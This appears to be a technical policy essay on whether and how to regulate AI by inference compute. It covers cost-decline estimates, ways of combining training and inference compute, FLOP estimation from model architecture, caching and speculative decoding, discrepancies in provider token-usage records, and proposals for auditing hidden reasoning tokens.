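Each point on these curves averages up to ten different models, so the curves don't show what happens when one model gets more compute. A model may write millions of tokens because it is weak and rambles, and a band full of such models would look like a plateau even if a strong model could have kept improving. The curves also have to flatten as scores approach 100%. For most closed models, the training compute figure is an outsider's estimate, with errors that Ruiloba Portilla says are large enough to change the exchange rate.

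The analysis also covers only single runs, not repeated attempts, which can be very effective when a computer can check the result. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will almost always fail in a single run, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 460.

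Without a checker, the user has to pick the right answer from the model's attempts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) shows why majority voting, the obvious way to do this, stalls. If each question has one right and one wrong option and the model is right less than half the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. A threshold in FLOP can't distinguish between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing an exploit that can be run on a test machine, and tasks whose results are not, such as planning a biological weapon.

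Agents are the other big omission, because three of the four main benchmarks are sets of exam questions. The best 2026 evidence on long agent runs is a note by METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The note treats an agent's score as a curve that depends on spending, and reviews ways to reduce that curve to one number. A score at a fixed budget works well if the curve flattens early, but if the curve keeps rising, the score mostly reflects how much the tester chose to spend.

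The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, capped one evaluation at 2.5 million tokens. It said that without the cap, models succeeded too often for it to calculate their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The cap is sensible for comparing models, but an attacker has no reason to stop there.

METR also quotes two 2026 studies on how newer models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gains between generations came mainly from completing more tasks and completing them more reliably, and less from efficiency. In simulated multi-step cyberattacks, Folkerts and colleagues found that newer models needed fewer tokens and that some kept making progress where others stopped. If an older model stops for good, extra inference can't make up for what it lacks, which again favours rules about the model itself.

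Inference may also be only part of the compute an agent uses on a task. METR recommends also counting the cost of any experiments the agent runs. An agent that uses a million tokens to design training runs and then launches them on 500 chips has done most of its computing outside inference.

### How a fixed threshold would drift

If legislators set a threshold at the amount of inference compute that today's models need for a dangerous task, the threshold will gradually stop covering that task, because later models will need less.

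How quickly this would happen is very uncertain. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with the cheapest model that reached a given score. This cost fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The average weighted by the precision of each estimate was a factor of 32,000 a year, mostly because of one score level where the starting price was that of o1, which was very expensive to run. Without that level, the weighted average was a factor of 27.

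*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell much more slowly, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. It used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and considered only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The rate varied widely with performance, from a factor of 1.7 a year among the lowest scorers on GPQA-Diamond to 31 among the highest.

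| Estimate | Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $1,000 task after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, lowest GPQA-Diamond scores | 1.7 times | $346 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | about 3 times | $111 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main result | 5 to 10 times | $40 to $10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, highest GPQA-Diamond scores | 31 times | $1.04 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | 73 times | $0.19 |

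All of these figures are based on prices, which can fall because a company cuts its profit margin or buys cheaper chips. Neither change would affect a threshold set in FLOP. To isolate the technical improvement, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition keeps margins low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, which is the closest of these figures to a fall in operations. At that rate, a task that takes 10¹⁸ FLOP today would take about 10¹⁷ in two years. The training compute needed for a given level of performance also falls, by a factor of 2 to 6 a year according to estimates cited by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. Inference thresholds set in operations may therefore not become outdated much faster than the training thresholds already in law.

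Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, also estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. Its example shows why the choice of unit matters. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached that score with 5 million, almost nine times fewer, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token was more expensive. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models that learn from larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work.

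Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks is rising an estimated 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA-Diamond came with higher spending on inference. A fixed threshold would therefore miss more and more of the tasks it was meant to catch, while ordinary customers with demanding work would start to cross it.

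### Adding the two kinds of compute

If training and inference can substitute for each other, a regulator could try to count both. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a weighted sum of logarithms, which they call straightforward but imperfect:

C = a log(training compute) + b log(inference compute)

They don't give values for the weights a and b. Forethought's rule of thumb amounts to setting a to 1 and b to 0.7, with inference measured as a multiple of some normal amount. With these weights, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP that answers questions directly scores 26. A model trained with only 10²⁴ FLOP that spends 1,000 times the normal amount of inference on each answer scores about the same, at 24 + 0.7 × 3 = 26.1.

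The result depends heavily on b. The second model scores 25.5 if b is 0.5 and 27 if b is 1, a difference of more than thirtyfold in equivalent training compute. Published exchange rates are uncertain enough to allow either value. The formula also has no ceiling. It would give a model trained with 10²² FLOP a score of 26.2 if somebody used a million times the normal amount of compute on an answer, although the benchmark data suggest that such a small model would have stopped improving long before that.

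Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting any inference compute above the normal level for a model of efficient size into training compute, and adding it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a normal level of about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. A developer who uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per request instead would be treated as having trained the model with 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold.

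The increase from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵ in the example is four orders of magnitude, but the paper calls it three. More seriously, 10¹¹ FLOP is roughly what such a model needs for a single token. At the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, it would have about 90 billion parameters and use 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. An answer of 5,500 tokens would reach 10¹⁵, so a customer who asked for a long report could push the model over the threshold. The idea could still work if the baseline covered a whole answer, but somebody would have to decide how long a normal answer is.

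Ord suggests avoiding the sum. A rule could cover models above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus those above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if their developers have trained them to use long reasoning. Regulators would need to know what a model can do with more inference, but wouldn't have to measure how much anyone uses. Since nearly all leading models now reason at length, this would be close to lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ for everyone.

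### Declaring a budget

Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, recommends regulating the inference budget directly. The paper identifies three gaps in current governance and pairs each with a reform:

- **Threshold decoupling:** a model below the training threshold can match frontier models by reasoning for longer. Providers should declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for one call to the model, and back this up with signed specifications and logs.
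- **Evaluation staleness:** a safety test at one budget doesn't show what the model can do at a higher one. Developers should test for dangerous capabilities at the largest budget they will offer.
- **Reasoning opacity:** outside auditors often can't see a model's reasoning, and visible reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Providers should log full reasoning for high-risk uses and let auditors see it on request.

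The paper's main example of decoupling is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matched o1's reported performance. A model below the EU's threshold can therefore be very capable, but the example doesn't show that inference was the reason. Both models reason at length, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. Better training methods could explain the result equally well.

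Testing at the largest budget seems the most useful of the reforms, because it measures the capability itself and needs no exchange rate. It also fits existing practice. According to Ord, the EU already asks developers, in its code of practice for the most advanced models, to take inference compute into account. A declared limit on each call is easy to check but easy to get around. Caparelli Piochi points out that an agent can make hundreds of calls in one task, and a user can run the same prompt 10,000 times without exceeding the limit. The declaration also depends on the provider controlling the hardware, so for models that anyone can download, Caparelli Piochi asks only for a note in the documentation.

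The poster also warns that an agent system's combined inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. This is plausible for a whole deployment but very unlikely for one task. If a model with 40 billion active parameters makes 500 calls of 50,000 tokens each, the task takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Matching DeepSeek-R1's training compute would take nearly two million such tasks.

### Per task, per user or per deployment

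Compute per task is the closest of the possible units to what benchmarks measure, so it is the most likely to track capability. But providers often can't see where a task begins and ends. If a customer's own software runs the agent, the provider receives the task as several hundred separate requests, perhaps mixed with requests for other work.

Compute per user is easier to add up and would catch repeated attempts from one account. But a firm that summarises 10,000 emails at 1,000 tokens each uses 10 million tokens, the same as an agent that spends all night trying to break into a bank's computer systems. The threshold would have to be high enough to exclude the firm, and the attacker could then divide the work among several accounts to stay below it.

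The total compute for a deployment is an even worse guide to what a model can do at its best, because a huge number of easy questions can hide a few that use a lot of compute. It is better suited to rules about scale, such as how much work AI systems do in the economy or how much of a company's research they carry out. Even there, the amount of work done with a given amount of compute changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A cap that held a company's research compute constant would still have let its agents do more each year.

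## Calculating operations from a model's design

Any threshold or cap in FLOP requires a way to convert tokens into operations. The usual way is to calculate the operations from the model's design, which takes no instruments. Someone who knows the design and exactly which tokens the model processed can probably get within a few percent of the true count. Outsiders usually know neither, and their estimates can be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

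### Two operations per weight

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a coding model, explains that each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. A model that uses N weights for a token therefore does about 2N operations on it. This rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

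N has to be the number of active parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the figures for an open model. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b contains 128 small networks called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.13 billion per token, so it needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, not counting attention. Using the total parameter count would give a figure about 23 times too high.

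Even with the right N, people can apply different formulas. To choose each token, gpt-oss-120b scores all 201,088 entries in its vocabulary. OpenAI includes the weights for this in the active count, but Kaplan and colleagues leave such weights out, which would lower the result by 11%. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy used by inference, assumes six operations per parameter, the usual figure for training. If a rule didn't specify the formula, two honest companies could report results that differ threefold.

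### The attention term

The model also has to take earlier text into account. In each layer, it compares the new token with the key of every earlier token, then adds up the values of those tokens, weighted by how well they matched. Each of these two steps takes two operations per earlier token for every unit of the layer's attention width (the length of the lists of numbers it compares). The full estimate is:

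operations per new token ≈ 2N + 4 × layers × attention width × context length

Kaplan and colleagues use a factor of 2 where this formula uses 4. Their factor is correct on average over a text that the model reads from the beginning, because the average token has only half the text before it, whereas a token at the end of a long conversation has the whole conversation before it.

For ordinary models, Kaplan and colleagues treat attention as a small part of the total computation when the text is much shorter than 12 times the model's width. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so attention would require as many operations as the weights at about 197,000 tokens. Its developers mostly trained it on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and Erben and colleagues found that leaving out attention changed the estimate of its training compute by only about 6%. For a single million-token prompt, however, *Context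 Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) calculates 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for attention and 8.1 × 10¹⁷ for the weights.

In gpt-oss-120b, attention takes more operations than the weights once the context exceeds about 35,000 tokens, compared with about 98,000 for Llama 3.1 405B when it is generating text. Half of gpt-oss-120b's 36 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, but the other 18 attend to the whole context, with an attention width of 4,096. Each token of context therefore adds about 295,000 operations to every new token. Using only a few experts per token reduces the operations for the weights but not for attention.

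### A long reasoning answer

According to OpenAI, the smaller gpt-oss-20b wrote over 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on average in a mathematics competition. If gpt-oss-120b writes 20,000 tokens after a short prompt, multiplying by the weights takes 2.05 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The average token has 10,000 others before it, so attention adds about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP, for a total of roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁴.

If the model wrote 100,000 tokens instead, the total would be 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, more than nine times as much compute for five times as much text. A regulator who converted tokens to FLOP at a flat rate of 10¹⁰ FLOP per token would undercount the total by more than half. The flat rate is least accurate for long reasoning, the use of inference that worries people most.

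### A month of a large service

Suppose a service runs a model with 100 billion active parameters and processes 10¹⁵ tokens a month. Excluding attention operations, it would use 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month. That is twice California's training threshold and 20 times the EU's, which the service would pass in a day and a half.

Much smaller services would exceed it too. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) makes the same calculation for OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many companies' models. Using about 2 × 10¹² tokens a day and 100 billion active parameters, which it describes as too high for the open models of early 2026, it gets 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. At that rate OpenRouter would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 25 days. A threshold for a service would at least need to specify a period, such as a month, and whose compute counts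 when one company forwards requests to another.

### Text the model has already read

The estimate for the hypothetical service treated all 10¹⁵ tokens as processed afresh. In practice, prefix caching lets a model skip much of that work. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The agents resend the whole conversation at every step, so the logs contain 54.9 billion input tokens, but 95.7% of them came from the cache. The models generated only 187 million tokens. Counting 2N operations for every input and output token would overstate the work done with the weights 22-fold.

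Other coding data look similar. A benchmark described by vLLM (2026), which develops software for running models, has a cache rate above 96%. Chat probably has a lower cache rate. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's own figures for one day in February 2025, when 56.3% of input tokens came from the cache. For that day, counting every token would overstate the work on the weights by a factor of only 1.8.

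Cached text still takes some computation, because each new token has to attend to it. At a typical step in the logs, the model had 119,000 cached tokens, received 875 new ones and wrote 214. If gpt-oss-120b did the same work, four ways of counting would give very different totals:

| What the calculation includes | FLOP for one step |
|---|---|
| Weights, new tokens only | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Weights and attention, new tokens only | 5.0 × 10¹³ |
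| Weights, all tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Weights and attention, all tokens | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The second row is right if the cache is still there, and the last row is right if the provider has deleted it. Providers delete caches after a while to free memory, and Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came while a person was reading, thinking or typing. Misses made the servers process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new input contained. If the cache is deleted while a developer is at lunch in the middle of a task, the next step can take almost 70 times as much compute.

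*The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) uses the lengths of successive calls to estimate how much text a call could reuse. It does not measure reuse by providers' cache figures because they depend on each provider's policy. For calls less than a minute apart, the estimate agreed with the providers' figures to within 2%. A regulator could use the same method without considering how long each company keeps its cache.

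At this length, the result depends heavily on the attention design. If the regulator wrongly assumed that all 36 layers attend to the whole text, the second row would be 1.8 times too high. If it assumed that they all attend to only 128 tokens, the result would be less than a quarter of the true figure. Newer designs are harder to guess. DeepSeek V4 mixes several kinds of attention, one of which covers only the last 128 tokens, according to LMSYS (2026), a group that works on serving software.

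### Rejected drafts and padding

Many services use speculative decoding to answer faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the drafts up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. The large model does the same arithmetic for a rejected token as for an accepted one, so the operations per token of output go up. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, calculate the increase as:

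(1 − α)(γc + γ + 1) / (1 − αᵞ⁺¹)

Here γ is the number of drafted tokens, α is the chance that the large model accepts each one, and c is the small model's operations per token as a fraction of the large model's. With five drafted tokens, an 80% chance of acceptance and c close to zero, the factor is 1.63. The paper's examples range from 1.11 to 1.63.

Some newer drafters waste more. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) measured several on current serving software in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*. With one, the large model checked 16 tokens at a time and accepted fewer than three, so each token of output took over four times the usual operations. With Google's drafter for two of its Gemma models, the large model checked six tokens at a time and accepted about 3.4 in conversation. Each token of output therefore took roughly 1.4 to 1.8 times the usual operations, depending on whether the accepted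 count includes the large model's own token. One of the 2026 setups in Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* uses six drafts. A regulator can't apply one correction to everyone, because every drafter Ma and colleagues tested did worse on conversation than on code.

Speculative decoding can save energy even though it adds operations, because the chip fetches the weights from memory less often. Ma and colleagues measured a median saving of 54% when using the best drafter for each model and serving one user at a time. A rule that penalised operations could discourage a technique that produces answers faster and with less energy.

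Padding also adds operations. AI chips multiply numbers in blocks of a fixed size, and when a chip processes only one user's token, the rest of the block is filler. Ma and colleagues measured about ten operations for every byte fetched from memory in this situation. Each weight in their tests took up two bytes and needed two operations, so only about one operation per byte was useful, and the chip did roughly ten times as much arithmetic as necessary. With many users, the blocks fill up and most of this waste disappears.

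The waste from padding and the waste from speculative decoding overlap, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Ma and colleagues found that, for a single user, speculative decoding changed the operations per byte by only a few percent. The draft tokens seem to fill space in the blocks that would otherwise hold padding.

### Hidden attempts and helper models

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish between reasoning for longer in one attempt and making several attempts in parallel. A user may be able to guess from the delay that a model reasoned for a long time, but parallel attempts can finish together, so the delay may not reveal them. If a service writes eight answers of 20,000 tokens with gpt-oss-120b and shows only the best, it uses 2.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, compared with 2.7 × 10¹⁴ for a single answer. Erben and colleagues describe companies making synthetic data by generating 10 or even 100 responses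 for each one they keep. Generating that many for every customer would be very expensive, but a company might do it for its hardest or highest-paying requests.

Providers also run smaller models alongside the main one, for example to screen for dangerous requests. If the main model has 100 billion active parameters, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters that processes every token once adds 8% to the operations, not counting attention. If the classifier has no cache and reprocesses the whole conversation at each step of the coding task above, it performs about nine times as many operations with its weights as the main model does. Helper models therefore add little computation only if they have their own caches or process short texts.

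### Operations required and operations executed

All these complications arise because people use "inference compute" to mean two different quantities. Calculating from the model's design gives the number of operations the answer required. Measuring on the chip gives the number the hardware executed, which includes padding, rejected drafts and text that the chips processed again after the cache expired. Erben and colleagues note that drivers, compilers and the chip's instruction set can also affect the number of operations.

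"Required" also needs a definition, because a much smaller model can often produce the same token. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) had a 72-billion-parameter model write correct answers, then asked smaller models to predict each next token from the text so far. A 0.5-billion-parameter model predicted 92–95% of the tokens correctly. But when the small model wrote 64 tokens in a row before the large one took over, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points, and when it wrote the entire answer, by 54. The few tokens it gets wrong matter a great deal, so it makes more sense to define "required" by the model the company uses than by the smallest one that might have been sufficient.

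A workable test might be to treat an operation as required if leaving it out could change the answer. Hidden attempts are required because the service picks the best of them. Rejected drafts are not required, since Leviathan and colleagues proved that their drafting method leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. Safety classifiers are required because they can block an answer, though a rule about capability might reasonably exempt them.

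Regulators have to specify which of the two quantities a rule counts. Required operations suit a rule about what a model can do on a task, because a company's caching policy shouldn't affect whether the model crosses the threshold. Executed operations suit a cap on how much computing a data centre does, because an inspector may be able to compare them with the most its chips could have done. Either choice can be abused. If only required operations count, a company can disguise real work as waste, for example by claiming that speculative decoding checked four times as many tokens as it produced. If executed operations count, companies have a reason to turn off speculative decoding.

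### How wrong the total could be

Suppose an outsider knows only that the hypothetical service handled 10¹⁵ input and output tokens in a month and guesses that its model has 100 billion active parameters. The guess is weak because size estimates based on the economics of inference are uncertain by a factor of two or more, according to Li (2026) in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. The outsider can't determine the parameter count from prices either, because *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found different prices for models with similar active parameter counts.

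The table below starts from 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and combines the errors. The low case is a coding service whose model's attention covers only short stretches of text. The high case is a chat service with DeepSeek's cache rate and average context of about 5,000 tokens, and attention like gpt-oss-120b's. In the high case, one answer in ten is the best of ten attempts, the classifier adds 8%, and rejected drafts multiply the computation for writing by 1.8. Hidden attempts and drafts affect only the tokens that the model writes, so they raise the total by a smaller factor than they raise the computation for writing.

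| Source of error | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| Share of tokens not from the cache | × 0.046 | × 0.56 |
| Attention | × 1 | × 1.15 |
| Hidden attempts | × 1 | × 1.35 |
| Safety classifier | × 1 | × 1.08 |
| **Operations required** | **5 × 10²⁴** | **4 × 10²⁶** |
| Rejected drafts | × 1 | × 1.44 |
| **Operations executed** | **5 × 10²⁴** | **5 × 10²⁶** |

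The required total could be anywhere in an 80-fold range, from half the EU's training threshold to about four times California's. The errors are unlikely to all push the total in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. Still, an outsider couldn't use this number to enforce even a generous threshold.

Developers may consider their architecture a trade secret, as Erben and colleagues point out, but they could disclose it to a regulator in confidence. The regulator would then know how the computation for attention grows with context, and would no longer be uncertain about active parameters, which account for a factor of four. The remaining range would be about 5-fold for a model with attention like that of gpt-oss-120b and 18-fold for one whose attention covers only short stretches of the context. Most of that range comes from the cache, which depends on how people use the service.

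The regulator would also need a way to check the disclosure. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives a lower bound on a model's size from how much well-known text it can recite. This could expose a company that claimed its model was much smaller than it is. It would be less useful against a company that reported the total parameter count correctly but understated how many parameters are active for each token. Li found that total parameters predicted the factual knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, so tests of what a model knows give little evidence of its active count. The regulator couldn't infer the active count from the total either, because the share of parameters used for each token differs between models. It is 4% for gpt-oss-120b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b.

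If the company also reported new, cached and written tokens separately, the range for required operations would shrink to about 1.5-fold. Nearly all of the remaining range would come from hidden attempts and helper models. These don't appear in the model's design or on the customer's bill, so the regulator would need the provider's internal records to count them.

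## Counting tokens from providers' usage records

AI companies already count new, cached and written tokens separately because they charge different prices for them. Ansari surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of 22 May 2026 and found that all four send the customer a usage record with each answer. A regulator could therefore ask for these counts without waiting for new instruments. But the amount of compute per token differs between companies, and much inference is never billed.

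### What a usage record contains

Providers record similar information but arrange it differently. Anthropic's main input field excludes text that the model reads from the cache or saves to it. Total input is therefore the sum of three fields, according to Anthropic's notes, which Glitch9 reproduces in its own software documentation. OpenAI includes cached text in the input count and also lists it separately, according to an answer on its developer forum (*How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*). It treats reasoning tokens in the output the same way. Google also includes cached text in the input count, but its output count excludes reasoning tokens, which it reports separately, according to LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*.

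Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 come from the cache, and the model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer. If the provider doesn't save the new text to the cache, the three records would look like this:

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Read from cache | 9,000, separate | 9,000, within input | 9,000, within input |
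| Output | 2,300 | 2,300 | 300 |
| Reasoning | 2,000, within output | 2,000, within output | 2,000, separate |
| Input field plus output field | 3,300 | 12,300 | 10,300 |

The true total is 12,300 in every case, so a regulator who added input and output would get it right only for OpenAI. Programmers make similar mistakes. In *agent: Fix bug with double-counting tokens in Gemini*, Oleksiy Syvokon corrected software that added Google's cached tokens to an input count that already included them. In the example above, that bug would turn 10,000 input tokens into 19,000.

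The reasoning-token count is the least dependable field, at least when one company's model runs behind another company's software. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a user's record of gpt-oss-120b on Google's cloud shows no reasoning tokens, even though the same record contains the model's reasoning. A customer of Groq, which also hosts the model, reported the same fault in *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*. Another user called Google's Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's and got 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175, which left 142 tokens, or 81% of the total, in no category (*No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*). These are individual complaints, and the companies may have fixed the faults, but they suggest that a regulator should ask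 for the total token count as well as the count in each category.

Customers also can't reproduce the output count exactly from the text they receive. In *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a user asked o4-mini to say hello world and paid for 214 output tokens. Reasoning took up 192, which leaves 22 for "Hello, world!", a text of about four tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, output can include formatting tokens that the customer doesn't see. The discrepancy is negligible in a long answer but would matter in a total made up of billions of very short ones.

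### Why billing is the best meter so far

The token count is used day to day more than any other measurement of inference, and more people have a reason to question it, because customers pay by the token. Customers can also keep their own copies of the usage records. Anthropic's *Get Messages Usage Report* gives an organisation its daily totals, broken down by model, access key and team. OpenAI lets customers export up to a year of usage and cost data, according to its help page *Reviewing API usage and costs*.

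The bill may also cover some of the hidden work that a calculation from the model's design would miss. OpenAI says that in its "pro" mode for difficult tasks, it adds up all the model's work on the final answer and charges for those tokens at the normal rate. If pro mode makes several attempts in parallel, the count should include them. But *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the classifiers that screen requests, which are helper models, may well use computing power on Anthropic's side without affecting the customer's bill.

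The few published checks of billing accuracy mostly test whether a provider's records agree with each other. *AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools* (2026) compared the token counts included in 40 answers from Claude and Gemini with the providers' billing pages and found no difference. Because each provider had produced both numbers, they would have matched even if it had miscounted the tokens.

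Usage records are less reliable when a request passes through a reseller. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) sent the same prompts through ten resellers. For GPT-4o, eight charged what their own token counts and published prices implied, one overcharged by 7.6% and another by 62.8%. Seven reported no cached tokens, whereas OpenAI's own service reported that almost half the input came from the cache. The study also trained classifiers to recognise models by their answers. The classifiers correctly identified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, but they classified only 13% of the answers that one reseller sold as GPT-5 as coming from that model. A regulator would do better to collect counts from the company that runs the chips, because even an accurate token count gives the wrong amount of compute if it is attributed to the wrong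 model.

### The same text, different counts

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens, using a fixed vocabulary of pieces. Each company can choose its own vocabulary, so the same text can have different token counts at different companies. The count can also vary within one vocabulary. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word Damascus, which a model can write as two tokens (Dam, ascus) or four (Da, ma, s, cus). A model whose vocabulary lacked the longer pieces might always need four.

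Models can use different numbers of tokens to write the same word, which is a problem if a rule is written in tokens but not if it is written in operations. If two models each have 100 billion active parameters, one that needs two tokens for the word does about 4 × 10¹¹ operations, not counting attention, and one that needs four does about 8 × 10¹¹. Because the second model does twice as much arithmetic, a rule written in operations can use each company's own token count. A rule written in tokens would count the second company as twice as active, although both produced one word.

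Artola Velasco and colleagues are more concerned about a company that generates a word as two tokens and bills for four. The customer sees only the word, so they can't detect the overcharge. The paper proves that a pricing scheme can remove the incentive to do this only if the price is proportional to the number of characters. Counting characters would also make visible text comparable between companies, and any customer could do it. But character counts track computation less closely than token counts do, and no outsider can count the characters in reasoning that the company hides.

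Differences between models matter much more than differences between tokenisers. Leaving out attention, a token takes about 200 times as many operations in a model with a trillion active parameters as in gpt-oss-120b, so a token total is a poor measure of compute unless the company breaks it down by model. The number of tokens that a given chip can produce also changes over time. *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes Microsoft as saying that better software alone had increased the tokens it got from the same chip by 90% in a year.

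### What published totals leave out

Several companies have announced how many tokens they handle. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* gives early figures for OpenAI and Microsoft, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption* gives a later one for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives two figures for Google, which announced higher ones in 2026. The table converts all these figures to trillions of tokens a month.

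| Company and date | Figure as announced | Trillions a month | Stated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024 | 100 billion words a day | about 4 | Text that the company generates |
| Microsoft, early 2025 | 50 trillion tokens in a month | 50 | Foundry APIs |
| Google, June 2025 | 980 trillion tokens a month | 980 | Not broken down |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 billion tokens a minute | about 260 | API platform |
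| Google, October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month | 1,300 | AI products and interfaces |
| Google Cloud, April 2026 | 16 billion tokens a minute | about 690 | Direct API use of Google's own models |
| Google, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | 3,200 | Not broken down |

The rows are not comparable. OpenAI's first figure is in words, and converting it to tokens assumes that a token is about three-quarters of a word. That figure also covers only text that the models wrote, while Google's figures are for tokens "processed", which presumably include what the models read. Microsoft's figure covers only one family of services, as Tunguz notes. OpenAI's later figure is for its API, so it probably leaves out most use of ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users.

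In their announcements, as reported, the companies don't separate input tokens from output tokens or say whether they count cached text. For the coding agents that Zhu and colleagues logged, the total number of tokens was almost 300 times the number that the models wrote. A company with similar traffic could truthfully announce either figure.

The Decoder objects that Google's number mostly reflects computing effort and is a weak measure of how much people use its products. A regulator who wanted to measure computing effort wouldn't need the number to track use, but it is a poor measure of effort too. It counts every token equally, whether the token comes from a small model's short search summary or an answer from Google's largest model.

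If Google's two figures from 2026 are comparable, direct API customers account for only about a fifth of its tokens. Much of the rest presumably goes to products such as search. Google evidently counts those tokens too, but nobody pays for them by the token, so there are no customer invoices to check the count against.

A company's own use of its models may not appear on any bill, because its engineers can run them directly on the company's chips. Invoices would therefore miss a great deal at a company like Anthropic, which uses most of its compute for R&D. Recording this use is fairly simple technically, since the software that runs a model has to keep track of its tokens whoever makes the request. A regulator could require companies to log internal jobs in the same format as customer requests and to include each job's purpose. Checking that they had logged every job would be much harder.

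### Can outsiders check hidden reasoning?

Customers may be unable to see most of the output they pay for. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows an OpenAI usage record in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were hidden reasoning, so the customer could check only 11% of the count against the text. Researchers have proposed several kinds of audit, which differ mainly in how much help they need from the provider.

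The least demanding approach is to estimate the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. Wang and colleagues trained small models to do this. The better ones were within 33% of the true number for about 88% of general questions, but for only 58–64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Errors partly cancel out over many answers, so the predicted totals were off by roughly 5–17%, which would be within the European Commission's 30% margin. However, the tests used honest records from DeepSeek's models, and the provider must supply examples of its real reasoning to train the estimating models.

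In *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the provider computes a numerical fingerprint of every hidden token and of the passage around it. It combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, whose single top value would change if anyone altered an entry, and commits to them by giving that value to a trusted auditor. The auditor then requests a random sample of the entries and uses small neural networks to check whether the sampled tokens fit their passages and whether the passages are relevant to the answer.

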